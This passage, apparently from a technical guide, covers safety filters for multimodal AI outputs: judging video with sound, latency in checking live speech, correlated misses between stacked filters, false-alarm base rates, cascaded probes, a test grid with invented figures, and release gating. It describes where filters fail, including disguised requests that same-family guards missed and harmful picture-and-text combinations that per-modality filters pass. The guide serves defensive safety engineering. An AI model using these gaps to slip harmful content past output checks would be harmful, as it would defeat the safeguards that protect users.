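Checking the finished output requires a judge that can understand it. Jiang and colleagues had three AI models judge generated videos with sound, and all three agreed on only 62% of them, while three human experts all agreed on 96%. People who inspected the AI verdicts found cases where the models missed harm that came from sound and picture together. For video with sound, a developer should have people check a sample of the automatic judgments.

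Live speech is harder to check because the system can't take back a word the user has heard. If a voice speaking 150 words a minute keeps talking during the check, the user hears three or four unchecked words in a delay of 1.4 seconds and eight in a delay of 3.2 seconds. Holding the speech until the check finishes avoids this but slows the conversation. *VoiceSHIELD-Small* (2026) estimates that transcribing and then classifying speech adds 250 to 320 milliseconds, enough to make a voice agent feel worse to use.

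As a compromise for text, *SentGuard* (2026) checks each sentence in a small buffer before releasing it. Because a harmless sentence can lead to a harmful one, the filter in *Predict, Don't React* (2026) predicts from a partial reply whether the rest will be harmful. It performed about as well as strong filters that receive the whole text. Both methods suit speech systems that generate internal text ahead of the audio, which still needs its own check.

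The check also has to cover everything the user hears. *Ottilie* (2026) describes a live shopping host with a synthetic voice, and its output check covers viewers' names and prepared fallback lines as well as the model's replies.

### How much a second filter adds

Suppose two filters each miss 10% of harmful outputs. The share that gets past both is

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

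Suppose two filters each miss 10% of harmful outputs, and an output gets through only if both miss it. If their errors are independent, 0.10 × 0.10 = 1% get through. If the second filter misses 60% of what the first missed, 0.10 × 0.60 = 6% get through. Out of 10,000 harmful outputs, that is 600 instead of 100. Each filter misses 1,000 in either case, so their individual miss rates don't show the difference. The developer has to run both filters on the same outputs and count the shared misses.

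OpenAI's two checks for Images 2.0 had mild overlap in what they missed, but filters built on the same base model may share more of their misses. On one Omni-UBench set of disguised requests, OmniGuard, GuardReasoner-Omni and the larger base model they share each caught almost none, while Gemini 2.5 Flash caught nearly all. On that set, adding a second filter from a different family would have helped much more than adding another from the same family.

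### How many harmless outputs a filter blocks

False alarms matter more when harmful outputs are rare. Suppose a service produces a million outputs a day, and 1 in 1,000 is harmful. A filter that catches 90% of harmful outputs and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones would block

0.90 × 1,000 = 900 harmful outputs

0.01 × 999,000 = 9,990 harmless outputs

Only about 8% of the blocked outputs would be harmful. The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.09% for half of them to be harmful.

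Published rates are often far higher. On 550 harmless controls, PerceptGuard flagged 8.6% and GuardReasoner-Omni 24%. *SelfGuard* (2026) reports that its filter flagged 18% of harmless inputs with safety-sensitive wording. These inputs are harder to classify than ordinary traffic, so multiplying these rates by a million would overstate the number of false alarms. But people who ask about medicine or history may often be wrongly flagged.

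A very low published false-alarm rate needs checking too. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) points out that the researchers in one study, which reported rates of 0.0% to 0.4%, had already removed harmless images that the guard flagged. A developer should measure false alarms on a random sample of real traffic. If the guard raised no false alarms in 3,000 harmless outputs, the true rate would be below about 0.1%, with 95% confidence.

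Each extra filter that can block on its own adds false alarms. Three filters that each flag a different 1% of harmless outputs would together block 3%, or nearly 30,000 a day in this example.

### Keeping separate filters as cheap layers

A developer who adds a joint guard should usually keep the separate filters. They can be better in their own modality, and harmless content in other modalities doesn't affect their results. They also use little enough compute to run on everything.

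*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a cascade that saves money this way. A cheap probe handles the clear cases, and a prompted language model judges only those between two thresholds. If the probe costs 1 unit, the language model costs 100, and 5% of cases are uncertain, the average cost is

1 + 0.05 × 100 = 6 units

instead of 100.

This shortcut is risky for requests with several parts if the first layer is a per-modality filter. A text filter may classify "good to eat" as harmless with complete confidence, because it never receives the photograph of the death cap. Per-modality filters can safely block a request with several parts, but any such request they don't block should go to the joint guard, even when they all give it a low score.

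### Building the test grid

The test should cover every combination of the kinds of request the product accepts and the kinds of answer it can give. Each request should appear in matched forms, as in the refusal tests. Some requests should be harmful in every form, and others only when a picture and a sentence are combined.

Testers have to check the converted requests first, because a defective picture makes the product look safer than it is. When Pan and colleagues turned written requests into generated media, only 81% of the pictures and 74% of the videos passed the first check. Those that failed were often missing an object.

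The numbers below are invented. Each cell shows how many harmful answers reached the user out of 300 harmful requests that the system understood.

| Request | Written answer | Picture | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typed | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Spoken | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Text inside a picture | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Picture and text, harmful only together | 3 | 19 | 5 |

The overall rate of 1.25% (45 in 3,600) sounds acceptable but hides a rate of 6.3% in the worst cell. A consistency score doesn't solve this, because a system can be equally bad everywhere. In Pan and colleagues' benchmark, the most consistent of the eleven models also had the lowest average safety score.

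Each cell needs three additions:

- Harmless controls that reuse the same pictures, sentences and voices, plus blank and silent inputs.
- A comprehension check, with a separate record of requests the system didn't understand. If it understands too few to fill a cell, that cell is untested, and the developer shouldn't count it as a pass.
- One run with reasoning off and another at the highest setting, with a note of whether the model refused or a filter acted.

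### Deciding whether to release

The developer should set the limits before seeing any results. Suppose the limit for moderately harmful content is 3% in every cell. The cell with 19 harmful answers clearly exceeds it, so the developer should stop the release. The cell with 5 has a measured rate of 1.7%, but the true rate could be as high as about 3.5% (at 95% confidence), so the release should wait for more tests. For the most harmful content, such as sexual material involving children or serious help with a biological weapon, one confirmed harmful answer in any cell should stop the release.

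Developers should also delay a release if false alarms make the product unusable for legitimate work. They should then improve the filter, because raising its threshold may reduce false alarms only by missing more harmful requests. After any change to the threshold, they need to run the harmful requests again.

The decision should be made by a named safety lead who doesn't report to whoever is responsible for the launch date. The team that built the filter can explain a failure but shouldn't be able to waive it. If the chief executive wants to overrule the safety lead, they should send the board their written reasons and the results for the failed cell. A smaller step is often available. In the example, the company could turn off picture answers to requests that combine a picture with text, and release the rest once the uncertain cell has passed.

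The developer should rerun the whole grid after any update to the language model, the generator or a filter, and after adding a new input, output or reasoning setting. For each rerun, the developer should keep part of the test set the same so that results are comparable, and make part of it new and hidden from the people who train the filters. A probe needs refitting whenever the generator changes, even if the update was only meant to sharpen the pictures.
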